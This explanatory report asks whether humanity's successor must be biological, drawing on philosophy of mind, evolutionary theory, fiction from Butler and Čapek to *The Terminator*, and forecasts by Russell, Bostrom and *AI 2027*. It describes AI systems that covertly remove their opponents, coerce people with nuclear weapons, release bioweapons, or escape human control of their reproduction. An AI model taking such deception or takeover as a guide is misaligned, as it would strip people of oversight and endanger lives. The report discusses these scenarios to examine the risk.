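# Must humanity's successor be biological? Machine intelligence and the fear of displacement

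## What the question asks

Humans have the decisive say over what happens to the Earth's resources and which other species survive, a position this report calls dominance. Humanity's successor would be whatever held that position after us, whether or not it descended from us, and humanity would be displaced if it lost the position to something else. Samuel Butler suggested in an 1863 letter that machines might succeed us, and some computer scientists and philosophers now take the suggestion seriously. A common reply is that machines are not alive, and that only something alive could take our place.

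The computer scientist Stuart Russell sets out the modern worry in *If We Succeed* (2022). He argues that our intelligence gives us power over other species, that we will build systems with superhuman intelligence, and that we therefore face the problem of keeping power, forever, over things more powerful than we are. Russell traces the thought to Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, who told a Manchester audience in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control" at some stage. None of these steps mentions biology, so anyone who thinks a successor must be alive needs to show which step requires it.

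Whether a machine successor is possible, whether it is likely, and whether it would be good or bad are also separate questions. Someone can think it possible but very unlikely, or expect it and look forward to it.

### Three readings of "must be biological"

On the conceptual reading, only living things can be intelligent, because being alive is part of what intelligence is. One clear case of an intelligent thing that is not alive would refute this, but whether we already have one depends on how we define intelligence. Russell reports that AI researchers settled on calling a machine intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. AlphaGo, which beat the world Go champion Ke Jie in 2017, meets that standard when playing Go, and it is not alive. Defenders of the conceptual reading can answer that AlphaGo only imitates intelligence, since it feels and understands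 nothing. They are free to use the word that way, but the claim then offers little comfort, because a system that outplanned every government would have the same effects whether or not we called its planning intelligent.

On the practical reading, the idea of an intelligent machine makes sense, but nobody can build one good enough to take over. A brain comes with a body that feeds itself, heals and reproduces, and perhaps no machine will match the combination. A set of machines would refute this view if they did all the work on which human dominance rests, from scientific research to mining ore and mending power lines, and kept doing it without people. Russell asks what evidence there could be that no physically possible arrangement of atoms can outperform the human brain. That is a good question for someone who says "never", but it doesn't settle whether anyone can build such a machine,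 because physics permits many things that nobody knows how to manufacture.

Evidence from animals has a similar limit. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* notes that complex cognition evolved separately in mammals, birds and cephalopods (octopuses and their relatives), whose nervous systems differ fundamentally. So complex cognition doesn't require any single wiring plan. But all of these animals are alive, as the practical reading would lead us to expect.

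The historical reading is a forecast that the next dominant intelligence will be biological. Only events could refute it, for instance if machines took control of the world's energy and industry against human wishes before any living rival did. It could come true for reasons unrelated to the limits of machines. A nuclear war might destroy the chip factories and leave rats to evolve into the next dominant intelligence, or parents might engineer smarter children before anyone builds a machine that surpasses humans.

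If the conceptual claim is true, the other two follow, because nobody can build something that cannot exist. The forecast could be correct even if the other two claims are false.

### Intelligence, consciousness, life and dominance

Arguments about succession often start with one of these four things and end with another. Most often, they start with consciousness and end with intelligence. In *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious*, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio rejects as "bizarre" the idea that minds do not depend on their substrate, the physical material that supports them. He argues that experience begins as the experience of a particular kind of organism in a particular state. Others dispute this even for consciousness. *Anesthesia for non-traditional consciousness* states that a nervous system like ours is "not conceptually necessary". Even if Damasio is right and a machine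 would feel nothing, it does not follow that the machine would lose a contest with us.

John Searle's Chinese Room, the best-known argument against machine understanding, shows the gap well. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, sits in a room and follows a rulebook for shuffling Chinese symbols, and so produces answers that a Chinese speaker would accept. Loginov, Vasilyev and colleagues (2026), in *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room*, reduce the argument to its bones: programs are purely syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for semantics, understanding is semantic, so programs are not sufficient for understanding. They stress that Searle means conscious understanding. He grants the performance from the outset, since the room answers correctly by hypothesis. A machine that managed a power grid as the room manages a conversation would be no less effective for understanding nothing.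 (Loginov and colleagues doubt that a room so cut off from the world could keep up an unrestricted conversation. If they are right, competence and understanding may be harder to pull apart than Searle supposed.)

Russell likewise thinks that machines could take control without becoming conscious. He fears a future in which highly competent machines pursue fixed objectives that people specified badly.

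Life is harder to define. Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026), in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, note that many people treat the capacity to reproduce as a defining criterion. Others look to autopoiesis, a system's continual production and repair of its own parts and boundary. A bacterium meets both criteria without a brain. A machine might one day meet them too, so a robot could satisfy the requirement that humanity's successor be alive. "Biological" therefore has to mean something narrower than "alive", roughly an organism with the cellular chemistry of existing life. This distinction may explain why accounts of the neuroscientist Anil Seth's position seem to differ. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* attributes to him the view that only living things can be conscious, while Loginov and colleagues attribute to him a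 "substrate flexibility" on which consciousness could exist in several physical media, but not all. The two views are compatible if something could be alive without cells.

Dominance is a matter of power, which Russell defines as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others. It does not require superiority in every mental skill. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans for strings of digits but still live at our discretion. Doing harm does not require much intelligence either. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far cleverer than itself. So even a proof that machines can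 never be intelligent would not quite show that they can never displace us.

### Displacement without extinction

Russell calls his version of the worry the gorilla problem. Gorillas, he told the NZ Herald, have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the same parallel in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on intelligence far beyond that of the best humans in nearly every field. According to the summary on the Oxford Martin School's page for the book, our species owes its position to cleverer brains, and the gorillas' fate now depends more on us than on them.

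A displaced species can recover, dwindle or disappear, and its own efforts may have little effect on the outcome. Gorillas still survive, and human choices account for much of their recent gains and losses. According to the Jane Goodall Institute of Canada's *Hope for the eastern gorilla* (2026), mountain gorillas increased from 620 to more than 1,000 over the past two decades, which the institute credits to long-term conservation. Over the same period, Grauer's gorillas, the other subspecies of eastern gorilla, declined substantially. All gorillas remain endangered or critically endangered, and Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe's *Gorilla Numbers* attributes severe recent losses to bushmeat hunting and Ebola.

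The parallel with gorillas is imperfect. Gorillas lost control over their own prospects, but they never dominated the planet. For humans, displacement would mean losing both control over their prospects and dominance.

Displacement might also be gentler than in the gorillas' case. In an essay on the far future in The Conversation, "natural" humans live among software minds much as the Amish live in the United States, in a traditional society that the larger one surrounds and protects. Humans could go extinct if nobody offered that protection or if it failed.

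### The candidates

Another evolved animal is the oldest kind of candidate for humanity's successor and the one that worries people least. Gizmodo reproduces a passage from *The Ancestor's Tale* in which the biologist Richard Dawkins imagines the world after a nuclear war. Rats eat the stored food and corpses in the cities, then their numbers crash, and isolation and intense competition speed up their evolution. Within five million years, sabre-toothed rats hunt herds of giant grazing rats. Dawkins wonders whether, given enough time, rat historians might dig up our cities.

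Five million years is a reasonable scale for such a process. Gizmodo reports that humans and chimpanzees split six or seven million years ago, and Campanella (2024) puts the split from the gorilla line at around ten million. Nothing guarantees that intelligence would appear at all. Dinosaurs flourished for 160 million years without any sign that selection especially favoured it, and we have only one example of human-like intelligence from which to estimate the odds. Humans also occupy the niche that a rival would need, and would be unlikely to let one evolve. In practice, then, the rats could take our place only after we were gone, so the thing to fear in the story is the war.

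Engineered humans could arrive far sooner, since technology can change a lineage much faster than evolution alone. The essay in The Conversation lists drugs, microchips and genetic changes as ways this could happen. It predicts that the most enhanced people will become one or more new species, while a group that refuses enhancement will declare itself the "real humans". If the changes were purely genetic, the successor would be fully biological.

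Mergers of humans and machines are hard to classify as biological or not. In brain emulation, which is still speculative, a computer would run a reconstruction of the neural network in someone's scanned brain. The result would descend from a person but contain no living tissue. Other mergers would keep human bodies. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey, in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), argues that humans and their AI devices could become a single unit of evolution if children received copies of the algorithms on their parents' devices. The science news service idw describes a later version by Rainey and Michael Hochberg, in which humans supply reproduction and energy while AI serves as the informational hub. Such a successor would be partly biological, so a yes-or-no answer to our question would miss what is interesting about it.

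That leaves machines with no human component. They would need neither millions of years nor a prior catastrophe, and they are what people usually fear being displaced by.

### Minds, materials and selection

Functionalism is one of three terms from the philosophy of mind that recur in the debate. It is the view that what a mental state does makes it the state it is. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state typically results from injury and leads to distress and avoidance. The material that plays this role is secondary.

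Substrate independence is the claim that the same mental capacity can exist in different physical materials, such as neurons and silicon chips. It comes in degrees, since a capacity might run on several materials without running on all of them. The claim must also specify which capacity it covers, because one can accept it for playing chess and reject it for feeling pain.

Biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on properties of living bodies or brains that computation alone does not provide, so a perfect simulation of a brain might have no experience. A biological naturalist can still accept that unconscious machines might outthink us.

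Evolution by natural selection, in its standard form, needs things that make copies of themselves or get others to copy them, variation that the copies inherit, and differences in success that depend on that variation. Biologists have worded these conditions in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out two versions by the biologist Richard Lewontin. In 1970 he required offspring to inherit fitness itself, but in 1978 he required them to inherit only the varying traits.

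In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gives an example in which one type comes to outnumber another only because it copies itself faster. Every individual of type A splits into two after one day, and every individual of type B does so after two days. Each individual leaves exactly two offspring, so neither type is fitter by a simple count of offspring. But A multiplies by 2 each day and B by √2, or about 1.41. Starting from one of each, there are 1,024 As and 32 Bs after ten days.

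These conditions don't refer to cells or DNA. *Evolution at the Origins of Life?* summarises the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that natural selection is "substrate neutral" for this reason. Papale and colleagues drop even the requirement of reproduction. In their simulation, units that leave no offspring change their surroundings in ways that produce more units of the same type, and the types that do this best spread. AI systems do get copied, so the standard conditions are enough to cover them. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use the title term for systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without that control. A population that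 meets the conditions can evolve, but it won't necessarily evolve into something that threatens people.

### Where the positions divide

Four positions dominate the argument. Some writers hold that superior intelligence needs no biology, and so reject both the conceptual and the practical reading. Others hold that only a living thing could take our place, because of either what consciousness requires or what living bodies do for themselves. A third group expects enhanced or merged humans, which would make the historical reading wholly or partly true even if nothing prevents machine intelligence. A fourth thinks machines will remain tools, however capable, because people will keep owning and directing them.

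The positions differ on whether machines could be self-sufficient, powering, repairing and manufacturing themselves without human labour. They also differ on the effects of competition. Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect control over reproduction selects for whatever escapes that control. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replies, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), that selection does not by itself make AI selfish or dangerous, and that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. People who agree on both points can still disagree about how likely displacement is, and about whether it would be worse for machines to inherit the world than for humans to keep it.

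## Successors in fiction and popular writing

### Butler's letter of 1863

On 13 June 1863 the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, who had read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* while running a sheep farm in New Zealand. Writing under the pen name Cellarius, Butler asked what kind of creature would be "man's next successor in the supremacy of the earth", and answered that we are building it ourselves.

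His argument starts from how quickly machines had developed. All machinery, he wrote, descends from the lever, and in a few ages it had advanced to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, while animals and plants had progressed slowly by comparison. He spoke of a "mechanical kingdom" that had followed the vegetable and animal ones, and regretted that he knew too little to sort machines into genera and species. But he noted that machines often become smaller as they progress. His example was the watch, which descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day make clocks extinct.

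Machines don't breed by themselves, but Butler thought human choice could take the place of natural selection, because people keep and improve the machines that are useful to them. The botanist Asa Gray had drawn a similar comparison in 1860, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines. In Gray's example, owners try a new rig or rudder on an old boat and keep what works best for each purpose, until one primordial boat has become the scow, the skiff and the sloop. Gray used the comparison to explain Darwin's theory, while Butler asked where the process would end. He saw people giving machines ever more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would be to them what intellect has been to us. In the terms of Müller and colleagues, this is a breeder scenario. People control the machines' reproduction throughout, but they still lose their supremacy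 because they keep choosing the more capable machine.

Humans would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to us. Butler thought we would probably be better off that way. He argued that we generally treat our animals kindly, and that machines would treat us kindly because they would need us to feed them, repair them and produce their young. If every other animal in Britain died and foreign trade stopped, huge numbers of people would die, and Butler thought machines would fare at least as badly without humans.

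The weakest step in Butler's letter is the inference that machines will treat us well because they depend on us. A farmer who depends on his sheep has a reason to keep a flock, but little reason to care how any one sheep fares. Butler partly saw the problem, since he pointed out that machines can't eat us (and claimed that our taste for meat has made animals happier). Dependence can also end, as it did when engines took over the work of horses and people kept far fewer of them. Butler himself allowed that machines might develop reproductive organs, since their owners would like nothing better, and biologists now ask whether competition would favour machines that no longer depend on us.

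The letter closes with a call to destroy every machine at once. To anyone who objects that this is impossible, Butler replies that "the mischief is already done" and we are already slaves. *Babbage Meets Darwin* notes that commentators still disagree about whether he meant to support Darwin or criticise him. Whether or not Butler was joking, his reply raises the serious idea that people could lose dominance by coming to rely on things they can no longer switch off, without any machine wanting to take it.

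### What *Erewhon* adds

In an 1865 letter to the same newspaper, "Lucubratio Ebria", Butler took a different view, describing machines as extra limbs that had changed the human species, so that we are "children of the plough, the spade, and the ship". A reader today would recognise this as an early version of a successor that merges humans and machines. Butler returned to the idea of machines as rivals in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has destroyed its advanced machinery. The narrator translates *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to do so.

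The treatise adds an argument about consciousness, a subject the letter hardly mentions. Anyone who had seen the Earth as a hot, lifeless ball would have denied that consciousness could ever arise from it. It arose anyway, so the lack of consciousness in present machines is no assurance that later ones will lack it too. The writer then points out that a fly-eating plant closes on a fly but ignores a raindrop, and that a potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots towards the window. If such behaviour involves a little consciousness, the higher machines may have a little too. If it involves none, conscious humans descend from things without consciousness, and conscious machines might do the same.

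This argument works against the claim that a conscious machine is impossible in principle. It is less useful for deciding whether one will appear, because every ancestor of humans, back to the first cells, was a living thing, and a defender of biology can say that this was no accident.

*Erewhon* also answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce. It argues that clover needs bees to pollinate it, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. As *Babbage Meets Darwin* explains, Butler likened a complicated machine to a city or society and observed that other machines helped make nearly all machines. On this view, a population of machines can reproduce although no single machine copies itself, and people may help machines reproduce as bees help clover.

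*The Book of the Machines* is darker than the 1863 letter, which predicted machines free of envy and greed that we would look up to. It argues that relying on a machine's conscience would always be unwise. It also warns that machines, by evening out differences in human strengths, would relieve the pressure that keeps bodies and minds fit. It admits that existing machines are harmless but calls for the most advanced ones to be destroyed anyway, on the grounds that machines are changing dangerously fast and people should act while they still can.

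George Eliot took up similar themes in *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879). Her narrator imagines machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves, first taking the jobs of the less skilled and finally replacing everybody. *Babbage Meets Darwin* quotes her description of the resulting planet, full of "mute orations, mute rhapsodies, mute discussions" with no consciousness to enjoy the silence. The narrator is horrified that these successors would feel nothing. Eliot thus separated intelligence from experience a century before Searle's Chinese Room.

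### Successors that are alive

Other writers imagined biological successors. In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895), a traveller to the year 802,701 expects to meet advanced humans but finds two degenerate species. The Eloi, whom he takes for descendants of the rich, are pretty and childlike. The Morlocks, descended from workers, tend machinery underground and eat the Eloi. The traveller decides that intelligence is a response to danger and change, and that comfort dulled it. Neither species controls the planet to anything like the extent that humans do now. Travelling millions of years further, he finds giant crabs on a beach. Wells had studied biology under Darwin's ally T. H. Huxley, and he took seriously the possibility that no species would evolve to take humanity's place.

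The philosopher Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930) covers two billion years and eighteen human species. One species, the Third Men, builds enormous living brains, housed in towers and kept alive by pumps and chemical plants. The brains subdue their makers. Eventually they conclude that minds without ordinary bodies are missing something important, and they design a new species with bodies to replace themselves. Stapledon's successors are almost all biological, but some of the most important changes come from engineering and have little to do with natural selection.

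In Pierre Boulle's novel *Planet of the Apes* (1963), apes take over from humans who had trained them as servants and become too lazy to resist. The 1968 film moves the story to Earth and makes a nuclear war the cause. In both versions humans bring about their own fall, as they do in Dawkins's tale of the rats. The novel also resembles Butler's account, with apes in place of steam engines, because the masters hand over one task after another until the servants can manage without them.

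### The robots of flesh

Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*), the play that gave us the word "robot", is closer to these stories than to the ones about machines. It opened in Prague in 1921 and is set in a factory that makes artificial workers. The word "robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, forced labour of the kind serfs performed, and Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* credits Čapek's brother Josef with coining it. An inventor named Rossum has discovered a substance that behaves like living matter but has a different chemical composition. The factory mixes it in vats and kneading troughs and forms the bodies in a stamping mill. Michigan Public (2025) describes the workers as humanoids of synthetic flesh and blood.

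Čapek's robots rebel under Radius, a robot with an exceptionally large brain. Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, quotes him telling a sympathetic human, "I don't want any master. I want to be master over others." By then people have stopped having children. Another robot leader says that to be like people "it is necessary to kill and to dominate", a line displayed by the Computer History Museum. The robots kill nearly everyone and then find that they cannot make more of themselves, because the formula has been burnt and the people who understood it are dead. Butler had offered this kind of dependence as a reason for machines to be kind. Čapek's robots depend on humans just as much, but they recognise it too late for it to restrain them.

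English speakers began to think of robots as mechanical rather than biological almost immediately. The etymological entry *robot / android* quotes a summary of the play from March 1922, in which Edward Moore already calls the factory's products "mechanical men". In 1928 William Richards and Alan Reffell built Eric, a metal robot that looked like a knight in armour, and anyone who learned the word from Eric would have had no reason to think robots were made of flesh. Eric had the letters RUR on its breastplate, according to Popular Science's *In 1928, Eric the Robot promised the robo-butler of the future*.

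Čapek objected to mechanical robots in a 1935 newspaper column, published in English as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (1996). He had just read about a Moscow film in which such robots trample the world, and he insisted that his own contained no sheet metal or cogwheels. He had been thinking of chemistry, and of a substance in which life could have evolved had it taken a different path. The thought that machines could replace people filled him with "outright horror", and he called it an overvaluation of mechanics or an insult to life. But he conceded defeat because he thought the world "believes in machines more than it believes in life".

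So the man who popularised the word "robot" rejected the idea it now brings to mind. His robots are also hard to classify as biological or not. They are very nearly alive, and two of them have fallen in love by the end of the play, but they lack the cellular chemistry of existing life. If they ruled the planet, humanity's successor would arguably be alive but not biological in the narrow sense.

### Successors that are machines

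Isaac Asimov disliked stories in which robots turn on their makers, and invented rules that forbid his robots to harm people. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four great computers, the Machines, run the world's economy. When small errors appear in their plans, the head of the world government fears sabotage, but the robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the errors are deliberate. The Machines have concluded that humanity would suffer if they lost control, so they are quietly moving their opponents out of influential jobs. They displace humanity fully without killing anyone. Calvin accepts that humanity has lost its say in its own future, but she is content with the result.

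Dihal, a scholar of AI in fiction, warns against treating Asimov's rules as engineering. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, she calls them "a storytelling device" and finds it slightly terrifying that a US Navy report referred to them. Asimov's plots mostly depend on the rules going wrong or having unexpected results.

Brian Aldiss's "Neanderthal Planet" is closer to Butler's picture of humans as domestic animals, since its machines keep humans in a kind of zoo. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970, the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles and seals it off so that nobody can interfere. The computer links up with its Soviet counterpart and promises an end to war and famine in return for obedience. It needs no robot army, because it enforces that obedience with the missiles it was given.

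James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) features a similar computer, Skynet, which starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors. Its most famous machine has living human tissue over a metal skeleton, so the flesh that Čapek's robots were made of is now only a disguise. In *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep people in pods as a source of power while the people's minds inhabit a simulation. The physics is poor, since a body gives out no more energy than it takes in as food, and the machines could directly use the energy they spend growing that food. But a plot of this kind needs some reason for the machines to keep people alive, and *The Matrix* uses Butler's, that the machines still need us.

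These stories differ from the biological ones mostly in speed and human agency. Morlocks take ages to evolve, while Colossus takes over within days of being switched on. Wells's humans decline through comfort, but Jones's and Cameron's make a particular decision that somebody could have refused to make.

### From stories to forecasts

In the late twentieth century, scientists and engineers began to defend the idea as a prediction. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion calculations per second to match the retina, then multiplied by ten thousand to account for the rest of the brain, which gave ten trillion. He also plotted how much computing a given sum of money had bought since 1900. The amount had grown about a thousandfold every twenty years, and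 at that rate ordinary buyers would be able to afford a machine that powerful by around 2030.

The calculation is more than a story because readers can check each number. Its obvious gap is that it predicts when hardware will be sufficient but assumes that somebody will know what to run on it. Moravec further argued that machines would succeed us, because culture had long passed on information that genes do not carry, and machines would soon be able to carry culture forward without human bodies. He regarded these machines as our children and was pleased for them, as are some writers who welcome replacement today.

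Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at Reading, did not welcome the prospect of machine successors. His *March of the Machines* (1997) opens with a picture of the year 2050, when machines rule and keep some humans for labour. He argued that humans dominate the Earth because of their intelligence, that machines could become more intelligent than humans fairly soon, and that machines would then dominate. He supported the second step with small robots from his own laboratory that learnt to move about without bumping into things, a skill far short of what ruling people would require. He also didn't establish that whatever gave humans dominance over animals would give machines dominance over people, who own the machines, can anticipate the threat, and control the electricity supply.

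Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, extended the worry to other technologies in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a *Wired* article of 2000. He expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030 as the personal computers of the day, because electronics built from single molecules would take over when silicon reached its limits. Intelligent robots and robots that copied themselves might follow. Joy grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building with individual molecules) because all three could produce things that replicate, so a single mistake, unlike a single bomb, could keep spreading. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work, a milder form of Butler's remedy. Besides displacement by robots, he feared disasters that would leave no successor, such as an engineered plague.

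In *Novacene* (2019), the chemist James Lovelock forecast electronic beings that would design and build themselves. He called them cyborgs, although they would contain no flesh, and considered them a new kingdom of life. He expected them to think ten thousand times faster than we do, because signals travel much faster in wires than in nerves, and to see us roughly as we see plants. He took AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go and chess, as an early sign. Lovelock was optimistic partly because of his Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things help keep the planet habitable. He thought the cyborgs would need the Earth to stay cool, so they would protect the life that cools it. This argument has the same weakness as Butler's argument about kindness, but the weakness is more serious here, because forests and ocean algae do most of the cooling and a machine could protect them without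 keeping any humans.

*AI 2027*, published in 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a dated scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and improve rapidly. It is based on trends in computing power and in the length of the coding tasks that AI systems could complete. It has two endings. In the worse one, an AI that has been helpful for years releases biological weapons in 2030. Afterwards it keeps engineered, human-like creatures that sit in imitation offices and approve of everything it does. The scenario describes them as being to humans what corgis are to wolves. This recalls Butler's idea that machines would keep humans as domestic animals, except that these creatures are no longer quite human.

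Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, make a stronger claim that depends on fewer details. They argue that developers grow modern AI systems through training and do not design their goals, so a superintelligence made this way would almost certainly have goals that living humans are not useful for achieving. They include a story about an AI called Sable, but state that they cannot foresee how events would unfold and are confident only of the outcome. The book's case therefore depends on its argument about training, which could hold even if every detail of Sable's story were wrong.

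### What scholars found in the stories

People have imagined intelligent machines for nearly three thousand years. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) begins with golden attendants in the *Iliad*, who have minds and voices and serve the god Hephaestus. In another Greek legend he makes Talos, a bronze giant who throws rocks at ships approaching Crete. Cave and Dihal (2018), in *The automaton chronicles*, report that people have called Talos the first "killer robot". Neither the attendants nor Talos want to rule anyone. Servants that turn on humanity became a staple only later, after *Frankenstein* (1818) and *R.U.R.*

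The Society's report came out of four workshops in 2017 and 2018 with more than 150 experts, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and politicians. It covers the English-speaking West, and finds that popular portrayals there mostly give AI a body and tend towards extremes of hope or fear. One analysis presented at the workshops used a dataset of more than 100,000 film subtitles and identified control, or the loss of it, as a recurring motif in films about AI. Japanese fiction, by contrast, more often portrays intelligent machines as friends or tools than as slaves. If servitude makes rebellion seem natural, this difference may explain why Western audiences find robot uprisings so believable.

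*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) offers a more systematic classification. It surveys 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorts their main themes into four pairs, each made up of a hope and the fear that accompanies it.

| The hope | The fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
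| Gratification: AI fulfils our desires | Alienation: people no longer need each other |
| Dominance: AI gives power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us |

"Dominance" in the table means power over other people, which is narrower than the position humans hold on Earth. Control links the two columns, because the same technology inspires hope when people feel in charge of it and fear when they do not. Displacement appears in more than one row: Eliot's silent machines make us obsolete, Čapek's robots rise up, and in Butler's letter people lose the world while pursuing ease. The survey classifies what people have imagined, and it warns that these perceptions may be quite detached from the real technology and still influence how people build and regulate it.

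Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023) compared science fiction with expert opinion in *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence policy?* They interviewed technologists and writers and led an analysis of almost 100 recent works. They started from the gap between familiar tropes, such as the killer robot, and what AI is likely to mean for policy in the near future.

### What stories distort, and what they can show

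The most common distortion in fiction is to make the machines malicious. Villains who hate us, such as Radius and Skynet, are easy to understand. Serious versions of the worry don't depend on hatred. Asimov's Machines mean well, Butler's merely become indispensable, and the systems that Russell fears pursue badly specified goals. Someone who has learnt from films to watch for hostility could feel reassured by a system just because it is polite and useful.

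Fictional machines also tend to have human-shaped bodies. The Royal Society offers several explanations: we take ourselves as the model of intelligence, we picture machines in jobs that people do, and films need actors. Exceptions include the mainframe AI in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* and the Minds that govern Iain M. Banks's Culture. But British news media still used pictures of the Terminator when they discussed AI safety. Such pictures suggest that the danger will come from humanoid robots, when software that runs a company's accounts or a power grid might matter far more.

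Fiction also favors open war, because conflict holds an audience and stories about perfect worlds are notoriously dull. A war also gives the human side a chance, which a contest with something vastly more capable might not. In *AI 2027* the killing is over within hours, which is too short a conflict to sustain a long story. Gradual displacement is even harder to film, because there may be no particular day on which anyone loses.

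These distortions can do harm in both directions. The Royal Society worried that false fears would distract attention from present problems such as bias and privacy, and judged many popular themes to be decades if not centuries from reality. It made that judgement in 2018, before anyone could hold a long conversation with a machine, and "centuries" looks less plausible now. But the Society also reported that some workshop participants, discussing nuclear power, thought frightening stories had helped to make engineers careful.

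Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, goes further and traces the idea of AI as an existential risk to fiction that people have taken literally. If she is right, this history explains why the idea spread so easily, but it doesn't show that the idea is false. Ideas from fiction sometimes come true. Writers described trips to the Moon long before engineers made them possible, and those engineers had read some of that fiction.

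Fiction helps readers judge whether a scenario is conceivable. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) argues that stories let the public reason about such scenarios, so that people can dismiss unfounded fears and consider fears that at first seem far-fetched. A writer who works out how Colossus could rule without an army has answered the objection that a computer can't hurt anyone because it has no hands. But the answer is only as good as the story's assumptions, and a writer can hide a physical impossibility that an engineer would have to face, as the makers of *The Matrix* did with their human batteries.

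Fiction is poor evidence of how likely displacement is, because writers choose events for their interest. The number of uprisings in print reflects what readers enjoy, and would be about the same whether real uprisings were probable or impossible. Detail can also make a story seem more likely than it is. If a plot needs five events in turn, each with an 80 per cent chance given the ones before, the whole plot has only about a 33 per cent chance, even if every scene seems believable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983 that professional forecasters make this mistake. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations, and another the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher figure, although an invasion followed by a break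 cannot be more likely than a break alone. *AI 2027* invites the same error, but displacement does not depend on its particular plot, since many others would lead to it.

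## The case that superior intelligence need not be biological

The general case for non-biological intelligence doesn't depend on any story, only on four premises:

1. Intelligence, in the sense that matters for dominance, is a matter of what a system can do.
2. What brains do when they think is physical processing.
3. Materials other than living tissue can carry out such processing.
4. Nothing marks the human level as a ceiling.

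If all four are true, something that was never alive could be more intelligent than any human. Whether anyone will build it and whether it would take over are separate questions.

The first premise is largely a choice of definition. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom says a superintelligence must be far better than any human in areas that include social skills and scientific creativity. He leaves open whether it has experiences and what it is made of, so brain cortex grown in a laboratory would qualify. As with Searle's room, a lack of experiences would not make it less effective.

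Few scientists dispute the second premise. Drugs and injuries change how people think, as we'd expect if thinking is a physical process in the brain. People who believe an immaterial soul does the thinking will disagree. Most of the debate is about the third and fourth premises.

### Turing's contribution

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) defended the first premise by replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Because the interrogator sees only typed messages, the machine isn't penalised for lacking a human voice or body.

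Turing admitted that the imitation game is harder on machines than on people. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away immediately by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might likewise fail to pass as human because it thinks well in a way that looks nothing like human thought. Failing the game therefore shows very little about a machine's ability, although passing is evidence of it.

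In 1950, Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. His date was roughly 25 years too early. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute games in which judges talked to a person and a program at once. When the researchers told the language model GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time.

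Turing supports the third premise with a mathematical property of digital computers. Given enough storage and time and the right program, a digital computer can mimic any machine that moves between a finite number of definite states. Charles Babbage designed his Analytical Engine in the nineteenth century to run on wheels and cards, yet in this sense it was equivalent to an electronic computer. Turing concluded that the use of electricity by both brains and computers is a superficial similarity.

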